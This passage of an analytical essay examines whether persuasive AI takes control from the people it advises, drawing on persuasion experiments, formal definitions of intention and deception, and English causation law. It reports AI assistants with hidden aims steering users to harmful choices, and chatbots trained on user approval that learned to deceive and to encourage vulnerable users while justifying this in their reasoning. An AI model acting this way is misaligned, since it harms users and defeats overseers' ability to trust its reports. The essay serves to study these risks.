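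The number of claims is a mediator that nobody randomised. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident or write longer messages, and either could have changed people's minds. A follow-up project came closer to changing the mediator directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

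The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the length and speed of human messages, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI no longer did better than debaters who had practised against it.

The participants' ratings offer some evidence about the two routes. With the restricted AI, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by 11.8 points, while ratings of how far they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about 6 or 7. So the restriction affected both information and feelings, but it affected information more. The speed and length of the replies influence both routes, which makes it hard to divide the effect between them, a problem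 known in causal analysis as a recanting witness. Participants also gave their ratings after the conversation, when those who had changed their minds may have given the arguments more credit.

Even if most of the effect comes from changing people's beliefs, it isn't clear that they were weighing reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the position is strong, and then the content of each claim would matter much less.

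Their findings about accuracy cast more doubt on the idea that a person can weigh and reject an AI's reasons. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Few people could check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes, and the freedom to reject a reason gives a person little control over her decision if she can't tell which reasons to reject.

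Most of the change in opinion was temporary. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An AI that talks to the manager in the morning may therefore have a large effect on a contract she signs that afternoon, but very little on one she signs next year.

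### Changing an opinion and changing a decision

The manager can come to think better of the supplier and still refuse to sign because she has no budget, or she can sign without changing her opinion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures changes in belief and changes in behaviour separately. It also distinguishes strengthening a belief from reversing it. A stronger belief need not change any decision, because the person may already have intended to act on it.

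*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both opinions and actions. An AI tried to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points but raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

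The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the models used one of eight strategies at random:

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |
| A ladder of growing commitments | 20.6 points |
| A concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Any combination the model chose | 23.7 points |

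Giving facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for obtaining signatures. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the two effects was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the 15 conditions of the first experiment, where the correlation was 0.05, are not many either. The two experiments do agree on another point, however. People who felt that they had learned more from a conversation changed their opinions more, but they were not more likely to sign. (This is a comparison between the averages of different conditions, so it may not hold for individuals.)

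If these findings are right, influencing people's beliefs affects what they think more than what they do. The two effects also seem to involve different people. Changes of opinion came mostly from those who had not supported the petition, while additional signatures came mostly from those who already did. An AI that gets a supporter to sign has changed her action without changing her mind about the issue. Whether that reduces her control is debatable, since she is acting on a view she held before the conversation. But a survey of opinions would miss this effect, so a company couldn't use one to show that its AI doesn't affect people's decisions.

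In the last of the experiments comparing AI with expert humans, participants chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Some of the AI's advantage came from people who would otherwise have given nothing, but more came from larger gifts.

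The experiment shows that the AI changed a real decision, but not whether it did so by informing people or in some other way. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, but participants rated it higher than the fundraisers on all seven possible mechanisms listed, including stirring their emotions and making them anticipate regret. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who have just been convinced may rate their partner highly on everything. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversation nor the fundraisers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

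### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the experiments on opinions, petitions and donations, participants could recognise what the AI was arguing for, even if nobody told them that it was trying to persuade them. An assistant that seems to be helping a person choose for herself is closer to the contract case. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested such assistants in a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants imagined a situation such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. They had four options, one that suited the situation best and three that were harmful in some way. They rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

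A neutral assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third had the same aim along with a list of psychological tactics. The trial inferred participants' decisions from their ratings:

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
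| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Some participants moved to a harmful option even after talking to the neutral assistant, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the rows, about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. The neutral assistant moved 31.7 per cent of participants to the best financial option, compared with 5.3 per cent for the assistant with a hidden aim. The abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the financial results.

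Giving the assistant a list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to produce them. This tells us little about how the assistant influenced people, though, because a capable model can find its own tactics without a list. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent of participants found the assistant that was working against them helpful, and only 13.2 per cent mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. All the purchases were imaginary, so the ratings are somewhere between an attitude and a decision.

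*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular readers made a real choice of e-book from a large catalogue, either with a search engine or by talking to an AI. The experimenters had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book would suit the reader.

| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in identifying promoted books |
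|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same AI, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI with instructions to hide its promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The design separates the effect of listing order, one way of directing attention, from the AI's other influences. When the AI put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, readers chose them only slightly more often than with the search engine, and the difference was not significant. When the AI also promoted them in its own words, the rate rose by another 34.4 percentage points. The AI's wording therefore had a much larger effect than the order of the books. We can't tell whether the wording changed what readers believed about the books or how they felt about them.

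The warning and labels made no significant difference to readers' choices, which is a problem for the idea that people keep control as long as they know about the persuasion. Readers may have decided that a sponsored book could still be a good one, and the results after the choice give this explanation some support. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar instead of their book, readers who had talked to a promoting AI were about as likely as the others to keep the book. After learning which books were sponsored, most of those who had kept theirs still wanted it, although the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had dealt with a promoting AI. But roughly two-thirds of all participants had preferred the dollar from the start, so little was at stake for most of them.

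A more detailed warning seems to work better, at least on beliefs. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the AI's tactics during the conversation, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the AI's aim than those of people without the interface. From a "Sponsored" label, a reader learns that someone has paid to influence her, but not which sentences are meant to do so or how. That could explain why the interface was more effective, though the two studies also measured different outcomes, beliefs in one and choice of book in the other.

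The interface may have helped people judge the AI's reasons, or it may have made them distrust everything the AI told them. Participants who saw the warnings rated the AI as less reliable and less ethical, which fits either explanation. If the warnings only caused distrust, they would also have stopped people from following good advice, and whoever decided when to show them would have gained influence over the decision.

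## Whether the AI aims at the person's decision

The assistants that misled people in Sabour and colleagues' trial had instructions to promote a particular option. An AI can also change a decision without aiming at it. Imagine two assistants that send the manager exactly the same slanted brief:

- The **sales-trained** assistant received a reward in training for every contract that a manager signed.
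- The **brochure-trained** assistant learned to imitate business documents, many of them sales brochures, and picked up their promotional style. Its training took no account of what readers decided.

Mediation analysis can't distinguish these assistants, because their briefs have the same effects. If an AI gains control of the installation simply by changing the manager's decision, both assistants gain it. But if the AI must also aim at that decision, only the sales-trained assistant can gain control, and we need a way to find out whether it has that aim.

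### What it takes to intend an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention within causal models. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that thing. They assume that the agent has probabilities for how the world works and utilities for the possible results, and they build up the definition in three stages:

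1. **Intending an action.** The agent had at least two options and expected this one to be at least as good as any other.
2. **Intending to affect a variable.** If the variable were certain to take the value that the action gives it, some alternative action would be at least as good.
3. **Intending a particular outcome.** The agent intends to affect the variable, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to be better.

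An agent may have several reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. A man who wants two relatives dead would plant a bomb even if one of them were certain to die anyway, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the test to fix several variables together, as long as no smaller set would remove the reason to act.

To apply this to the sales-trained assistant, treat its training reward as its utility. Let a signature be worth 1, and let slanting a brief cost 0.05, perhaps because slanted briefs are longer and the training penalised length:

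- Slanted brief: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85
- Plain brief: 0.2
- Plain brief, with the manager certain to decide as she would after the slanted one: 0.9

Since 0.9 is more than 0.85, the assistant would have no reason to slant the brief if the manager's decision were guaranteed. It therefore intends to affect her decision, specifically to get her signature. It doesn't intend the installation, because it would slant the brief even if the works team were certain to install the equipment. The brochure-trained assistant would write the same brief whatever the manager was going to do, so it intends neither the signature nor the installation.

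An assistant rewarded for installations is a harder case. The slanted brief gives it a reward of 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86. If the manager's decision were guaranteed, a plain brief would give it only 0.72, because the works team would be less eager. The assistant would therefore still slant the brief, so by this definition it doesn't intend to affect her decision, even though it relies mainly on her signature to get the equipment installed.

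Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a better answer here by refining the test so that it can guarantee an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. In 56 of every 100 companies, the slant wins a signature that would be enough for an installation even if the works team received a plain copy. In another 14, installation needs both the signature and the extra eagerness. If the signature is guaranteed in the 56 and the installation in the 14, the plain brief earns 0.16 + 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.86, as much as the slanted one. It would earn less with only one of the guarantees, so the assistant intends the signature in those 56 companies.

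Ward and colleagues revised the definition to fix a different fault. Suppose the best possible outcome for a video recommender is that its user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's third stage, the recommender intends that outcome even if it can't bring it about, but doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, even though it chose its recommendations for that purpose. Under the revised definition, an agent intends only outcomes that it believes it can influence.

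What an agent intends also depends on which variables the model includes. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. In the contract case, we can't ask whether the assistant intends to mislead the manager unless the model has a variable for what she believes. If we add one, and the slant works entirely through a false belief, the assistant intends that belief as well as her signature.

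### Deceiving someone

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that Ward and other colleagues developed from a similar account of intention. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent has a false belief about the proposition.
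- The deceiver does not believe the proposition.

They define belief by behaviour so that it can apply to machines. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Their example is a game in which a defender is strong nine times out of ten. An attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. Retreating is worth 1 to a weak defender, and avoiding an attack is worth 2. It therefore stands firm, and the attacker doesn't attack because defenders are usually strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and get both rewards. So the weak defender intends the attacker not to attack, and it deceives the attacker about its strength.

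Suppose the equipment in the contract case has a fault and the slanted brief persuades the manager that the equipment is sound. Both assistants leave her with the same false belief, but only the sales-trained one deceives her, because only it intends her to sign. It can deceive her without knowing about the fault, since indifference to the truth is enough. If it would have written the same brief whether the equipment was sound or faulty, it doesn't act on a belief that the equipment is sound, and the third condition holds.

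The behavioural account of belief seems too broad when applied to the AI that chose an easy trial of suppliers. The manager signs whenever a supplier passes, just as she would if she had observed that it was suitable, and she would refuse if she had observed that it was unsuitable. On this account, she therefore believes that the 70 unsuitable suppliers that pass are suitable, and the AI deceives her about them. Yet she knows that a supplier that passes has only a two in nine chance of being suitable, so she is taking a gamble whose odds she knows.

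### Four axes of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and describe manipulation along four axes. The two assistants differ on only two of them:

| Axis | Question | Sales-trained | Brochure-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing the person raise the system's reward in training? | Yes | No |
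| Intent | Does the system act as if it were reasoning or planning towards some objective? | Possibly | Not towards her signature |
| Covertness | How far is the person unaware of the attempt to influence her? | She doesn't notice the slant | She doesn't notice the slant |
| Harm | Would she have been better off without the influence? | Yes, if the contract is a bad one | Yes, if the contract is a bad one |

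Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. They are less sure whether manipulation requires intent. A definition without intent would cover a system that did something harmful once, by accident, while trying random actions, but a definition with intent would be hard to apply because researchers don't agree on how to measure intent in an AI.

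Incentives are easier to define. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its own reward by influencing that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the formal version from earlier work by Everitt and others. In that version, the system follows its best available policy, but one variable responds as if the system had acted differently. If this changes the expected reward, the system has an incentive to control that variable. The sales-trained assistant does best with the slanted brief, which gets a reward of 0.85. If only the manager's decision changed, to what it would have been with a plain brief, the reward would be 0.15, so the assistant has an incentive to control her decision.

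A causal graph can show where such an incentive is possible. The incentive requires a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forwards, from the system's action through the variable to the system's reward. For the sales-trained assistant, the path runs from the brief through the signature to the reward. The brochure-trained assistant's reward depends only on how closely its text resembles its examples, so it has no such path and can't have the incentive. A path alone doesn't prove an incentive, because the effect along it may be zero, as with a manager who signs every brief she reads.

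### An incentive without an aim

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the same kind of path runs through it. But the incentive depends on how training rewards the system, while intent depends on what the system learned, so a system can have the incentive without the intent. They discuss an AI trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the AI, it still carried on to the end. Training had rewarded it for collecting coins, but by Ward and colleagues' test it didn't intend to collect one. When the coin's position varied during training, the AI did learn to pursue it.

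The sales-trained assistant could have turned out like the first CoinRun system. Slanted briefs earned more reward, so training made its briefs more slanted, but it may have learned nothing about signatures. In that case it would write from habit, as the brochure-trained assistant does, even though its training gave it an incentive to control the manager's decision.

We could test whether an AI aims at a person's decision by fixing the outcome and seeing whether the AI's behaviour changes. If the company told the assistant that the manager had already signed, an assistant that aimed at her signature should stop slanting its brief, while one that slanted it from habit should continue. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model told him to call the emergency services and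 not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get him to seek help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Naming the explosive probably made the model recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm, but under the test the change implies that the model had intended to teach him. The same difficulty could affect the contract case. Even the brochure-trained assistant might write plainly if told that the manager had already signed, because it would then be imitating an internal record. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches intention only for a system that would choose the best policy under every change to its environment, and that departs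 from its alternative only when it strictly gains by doing so. It isn't clear how closely language models fit that description.

### Training a system to ignore its influence

If an incentive to control people's decisions is dangerous, a developer could try to remove it. Farquhar and colleagues propose doing so when a part of the world is "delicate", meaning hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's preferences. A path-specific objective scores the system as if the delicate part had followed its default course, whatever the system actually did to it. This objective uses the calculation for path-specific effects as a training target.

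They illustrate it with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 | Earns 1 |
| Take the short way | Gets nowhere | Earns 10 |
| Push | Person falls into the river, earns 0 | No use |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent receives its score as if the person had stayed on the path. The short way still counts as blocked, so pushing gains the agent nothing, and it takes the long way and earns 1.

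This doesn't mean the agent cares about the person. If she falls in for another reason, it takes the short route and leaves her there. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward rose to 1.43 because it sometimes pushed her by accident and then took advantage of the result. An assistant with this kind of objective might likewise exploit a manager's existing misunderstanding, even if it had no reason to create one.

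In the contract case, the company could score the sales-trained assistant as if every manager decided as she would after a plain brief. The slanted brief would then earn 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15, and the plain brief 0.2, so the assistant would send the plain one. But if the assistant is rewarded for installations, the slanted brief earns 0.28 − 0.05, or 0.23, and the plain brief 0.16, with the managers' decisions still held at their default. The assistant then sends the slanted brief because it makes the works team more eager. The real managers read it too, and 90 in 100 sign. The objective has removed the assistant's incentive to control their decisions without reducing its influence over them.

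Farquhar and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks chose the articles and learned from the users' clicks, and copies of the most successful networks regularly replaced the least successful. By design, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers then changed how they measured success, scoring each network as if users' preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults, in which preferences stayed fixed, drifted by a simple rule, or changed as they would under random recommendations.

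Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Random recommendations also changed users' preferences, though by less. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the recommender has no incentive to speed it up.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences in many directions. The experiments on AI persuasion only partly support this, because a single conversation moved opinions considerably, but most of the change faded within months. The method also needs a model of what people would have done by default. Over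 more than one step, experiments can't supply that model without further assumptions, so the developer has to rely on simulation or approximation.

An objective of this kind can also remove the incentive to be helpful. In a second game, Sahbane and colleagues rewarded an adviser when another player guessed a number correctly, but one time in ten the adviser could get a larger reward by causing a particular wrong guess. A path-specific objective excluded the advice's effect on the guess, and the adviser learned nothing because honest advice no longer brought any reward. A "shield" that checked each improved policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones worked better, and the adviser learned to report the number honestly. However, both games were tiny, and the shield had to examine every possible situation and start from a policy already known to be safe.

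### Language models trained on users' approval

Developers may unintentionally give an AI an incentive to influence people, for example by training a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. The chatbot's messages then affect its reward by changing the user's state of mind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what language models learn from such rewards in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

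One of their settings closely resembles the contract case. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time, and asked the chatbot for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its reward by greatly increasing the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happy with their adviser.

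They also tested whether the behaviour needs many susceptible users. In a setting like therapy, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them in habits such as drug abuse. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise these users from other cues when their descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because so little of its behaviour had changed.

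Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another AI judged harmful often helped more. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed, the filter changed the form of the deception. Instead of learning to claim that the booking had succeeded, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

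These results show that training can turn an incentive to influence users into behaviour that influences them, at least in simulation. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful in the same kind of training, but none of the feedback came from real people. It is less clear whether the models aimed at approval. A model with that aim would encourage only the users who reward it for doing so, but the model might instead have learned to associate one kind of user with one kind of answer. We could test which explanation is right by telling the model that the user's approval is already certain and seeing whether the encouragement stops.

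Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at the person's decision. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write down its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. They call this "motivated reasoning" because training seemed to have shifted the model's justifications towards whatever had earned a reward. A company that read the sales-trained assistant's reasoning might likewise find only concern for the manager, even if the assistant's briefs were perfectly adjusted to win her signature.

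### Whether control requires an aim

On Shepherd's account, control is success in carrying out an intention, so a system without intentions cannot have control. There is also a more practical argument for requiring an aim. If managers learned to discount enthusiastic language, the brochure-trained assistant would keep using it and win fewer signatures. If the sales-trained assistant had learned to aim at signatures, it would look for something else that worked, such as leaving out an inspection report. The managers' defences would therefore reduce the first assistant's influence but only redirect the second's. The booking chatbot similarly found another way of earning approval when the filter blocked one during training.

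However, the difference may not matter much to the manager, because the brief affects her decision in the same way whichever assistant wrote it. If the slant deprives her of control, it does so whatever caused it.

But a person can lose control without anyone else gaining it. A driver who skids on ice loses control of the car, and the ice doesn't gain it. Similarly, the brochure-trained assistant could reduce the manager's control over the installation without gaining any itself. So an aim seems necessary for the AI to gain control, but not for the manager to lose it. The company should still correct the assistant's briefs, since the manager's loss is just as real when the assistant has no aim.

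A second objection is that the aim may lie outside the AI. Suppose the developer tried twenty writing styles and kept the promotional one because it produced the most signatures. The assistant would then have that style because of its effect on signatures, even though the assistant itself did not aim at them. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about recommender systems, where repeated retraining and adjustment could favour manipulative strategies that increase profits. The answer is to apply the test to the whole process and ask whether the developer would have kept the style if it had made no difference to signatures. If not, any control the manager has lost has gone to the developer.

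The objection about side effects is harder to answer. The assistant with the path-specific objective slants its brief for the sake of the works team, and nine managers in ten sign as a result. Under the definitions of intention above, it doesn't aim at their signatures. The law sometimes uses a wider notion that includes almost certain side effects, which Ward and colleagues call indirect intent. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that standard, the assistant might intend the signatures if it can foresee them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation requires only an aim of some kind and recklessness about how one achieves it.

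Aiming at a person's decision can't be sufficient for the kind of control that the manager could object to. A maths tutor aims to change what students believe, and GPT-4 met the behavioural test when it tried to get a man with chest pains to call for help. The engineer may also have written his honest report to get the manager's signature, in which case he aims at her decision as much as the sales-trained assistant does. But if the equipment failed its inspection, the engineer would report the failure and lose the signature, while the assistant would leave the failure out.

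## When a person's decision breaks the causal chain in law and ordinary judgement

Courts have long dealt with differences like the one between the engineer and the sales-trained assistant, because many defendants bring about harm only through another person's decision. In English criminal law, much depends on whether that decision was informed.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the principle in *Causation in the Law* (2nd ed., 1985). Suppose one person creates a situation, and a second person, who isn't working with the first, takes advantage of it. If the second person's act is free, deliberate and informed, the criminal law normally relieves the first person of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call the second act an intervening act and say that it breaks the chain of causation.

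An outcome can still depend on the first person after someone else's decision breaks the causal chain. In the contract case, the slant and the signature both pass the "but for" test, whether or not the signature is an intervening act. If it is, then under the principle, the signature is the cause that counts. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams contrasted urging someone to act with putting a kettle on a stove. Urging may make the act much more likely, but it doesn't cause the act in the way that the stove makes the water boil.

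Hart and Honoré treated persuading and threatening as a distinct kind of relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act. They accepted that this relation can also make the persuader or threatener responsible for the result.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed about causation itself. In *Causing Voluntary Actions*, an essay in his 1970 book *Doing and Deserving*, he argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act. He held that the more we could have expected an act, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, whether or not it was voluntary. Someone who knows that nine in ten managers sign after a slanted brief can expect a signature, so on Feinberg's view the slant can cause the installation through the manager's free choice.

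His view fits the figures better, because a message that changes 70 of every 100 decisions has an effect in any ordinary sense. But the engineer's honest report makes a signature just as predictable, so on his view the report would also cause the installation. This is a problem only if causing someone's act takes control away from her. Feinberg can deny that it does, but then something other than causation must explain what was wrong with the slanted brief.

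*R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) is the leading English case on the principle. A man supplied a drug to another adult, who took it himself and died, and the House of Lords quashed the supplier's conviction for manslaughter. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), a later case on the same principle, the Court of Appeal quotes the Lords on when such a supplier could be guilty of manslaughter: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The supplier couldn't be guilty as an accomplice either, because the man who died had committed no crime for anyone to assist.

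By the same reasoning, a company would have a strong defence if its AI wrote an enthusiastic but accurate brief. The manager is an adult, nobody forces her to sign, and she knows what she is signing for. Her signature would break the causal chain, even though 70 managers in 100 sign only because of the enthusiasm. The rule makes sense as a way to decide whom to punish, and the academic lawyers whom the Court of Appeal discusses defend it as a limit on criminal responsibility for acts that are not truly the defendant's own. It makes less sense as a measure of control, because the result would be the same if the enthusiasm had changed only one decision in 100.

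### Whether a hidden aim makes a decision uninformed

English courts have recently disagreed about what a person must know to make an informed decision. In 2019 a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, an older man with whom he had a fraudulent relationship. Farquhar probably died from a combination of whisky and a sedative. He drank the whisky voluntarily and knew what it was, but the prosecution argued that he didn't know that Field, who gave it to him, wanted him to die. The trial judge told the jury that Field's giving him the whisky could be a cause of death unless Farquhar knew of that intention.

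The judges at Field's first appeal, in 2021, agreed. They compared Farquhar with a weak swimmer. Someone encourages the swimmer to enter the water and promises to help if he gets into difficulty, but secretly intends not to. The swimmer knows that he is swimming, but he doesn't know that nobody will rescue him, so he underestimates the danger. The judges reasoned that Farquhar likewise believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

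Different judges rejected this reasoning in April 2026 and quashed the conviction. According to the summary issued with the judgment (Court of Appeal, 2026), Field's secret intention didn't change the act of drinking, and his conduct with the whisky didn't differ materially from the supplier's in *Kennedy*. The judges in 2021 were right that a companion who won't call for help makes heavy drinking more dangerous. But Solicitors Journal's *Benjamin Field murder conviction quashed* reports that there was no evidence Farquhar thought the whisky put him in danger, and that he drank it regularly. If so, unlike the swimmer, he was probably not relying on a rescuer.

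The UK Supreme Court (2026) listed the prosecution's appeal for October 2026, and the justices later upheld the order for a retrial. According to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, Lord Leggatt said that intentions have no physical consequences until someone acts on them. Strong whisky is no more likely to kill a drinker because someone else wants him to die.

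Farquhar would presumably have refused the drink if he had known why Field was offering it. Field's lawyer argued in 2021 that the jury should at least have had to be sure of this. After the 2026 rulings, it doesn't seem to be enough that the missing fact would have changed the person's mind. The fact must also concern what the person is doing or how dangerous it is.

In the contract case, this means that the difference between the sales-trained and the brochure-trained assistant no longer matters. The manager doesn't know that one of them was trained to get her signature, but the equipment works equally well or badly in either case. The missing inspection report, however, could make her decision uninformed.

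However, whisky has the same effect whoever pours it, whereas a recommendation is worth less as evidence if the adviser gains from it. A manager who wrongly believes that an assistant chose its facts impartially will give them too much weight, even if they are all true. She is then like the weak swimmer, who also relied on something that the other person's intention made worthless. Lord Leggatt's argument is consistent with this conclusion, because it applies only when the intention makes no difference to the risk.

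### People who act as instruments

When a person is deceived into carrying out an act without knowing the fact that makes it harmful, criminal law may treat her as the deceiver's instrument. This doctrine is called innocent agency. If a doctor gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her that it is medicine, and she injects the patient, the doctor has killed the patient just as if he had given the injection himself. The nurse acted freely and deliberately, but she did not know that the syringe held poison. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, similarly makes a person liable for an act that he causes an innocent person to commit.

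Solicitors Journal explains that if the jury at Field's retrial found that he had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, it would not need to answer the question about the whisky. Farquhar could not have made an informed decision to swallow a drug he didn't know was there.

Whether the manager acts as an instrument depends on how we describe the outcome. If the slanted brief leaves out the report of a fault, she knows that she is having equipment installed, but not that it is faulty. The installation can therefore be her own doing, while the installation of faulty equipment is the doing of whoever deceived her. This matches what she could reasonably complain about, since she would have little reason to object to the equipment if it were sound, but has good reason to object that nobody told her about the fault.

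The AI can't be guilty of a crime, since criminal law applies to people and to organisations such as companies. Someone who used the AI to mislead the manager could be guilty, with the AI as one more instrument. The doctor is guilty of murder because he knows what is in the syringe. But if the slant came from training data and nobody meant to deceive the manager, there may be no one with the guilty mind that most serious crimes require.

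Innocent agency doesn't cover the AI that chose an easy trial of suppliers either, because it gave the manager no false belief.

### Impaired capacity and foreseeable choices

A person can also know all the relevant facts but be unable to use them well. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), an employer's negligence led to an accident that left a man severely depressed, and some years later he took his own life. The House of Lords held the employer liable for his death. Lord Bingham reasoned that his suicide was not the voluntary, informed decision of an adult of sound mind, because the depression caused by the accident had impaired his capacity to make such a decision.

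The employer couldn't rely on the man's decision because its own negligence had damaged his capacity to make a free and informed one. One judge, Lord Scott, would still have reduced the damages by a fifth to reflect the man's part in his death. The other judges made no reduction, but his suggestion shows that a court could treat a decision as partly a person's own instead of asking only whether it broke the causal chain.

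Reading a slanted brief doesn't impair the manager's capacity in this way, although it gives her poor information for her decision. *Corr* would be a closer precedent for a case where an AI talked to someone for months and encouraged a delusion.

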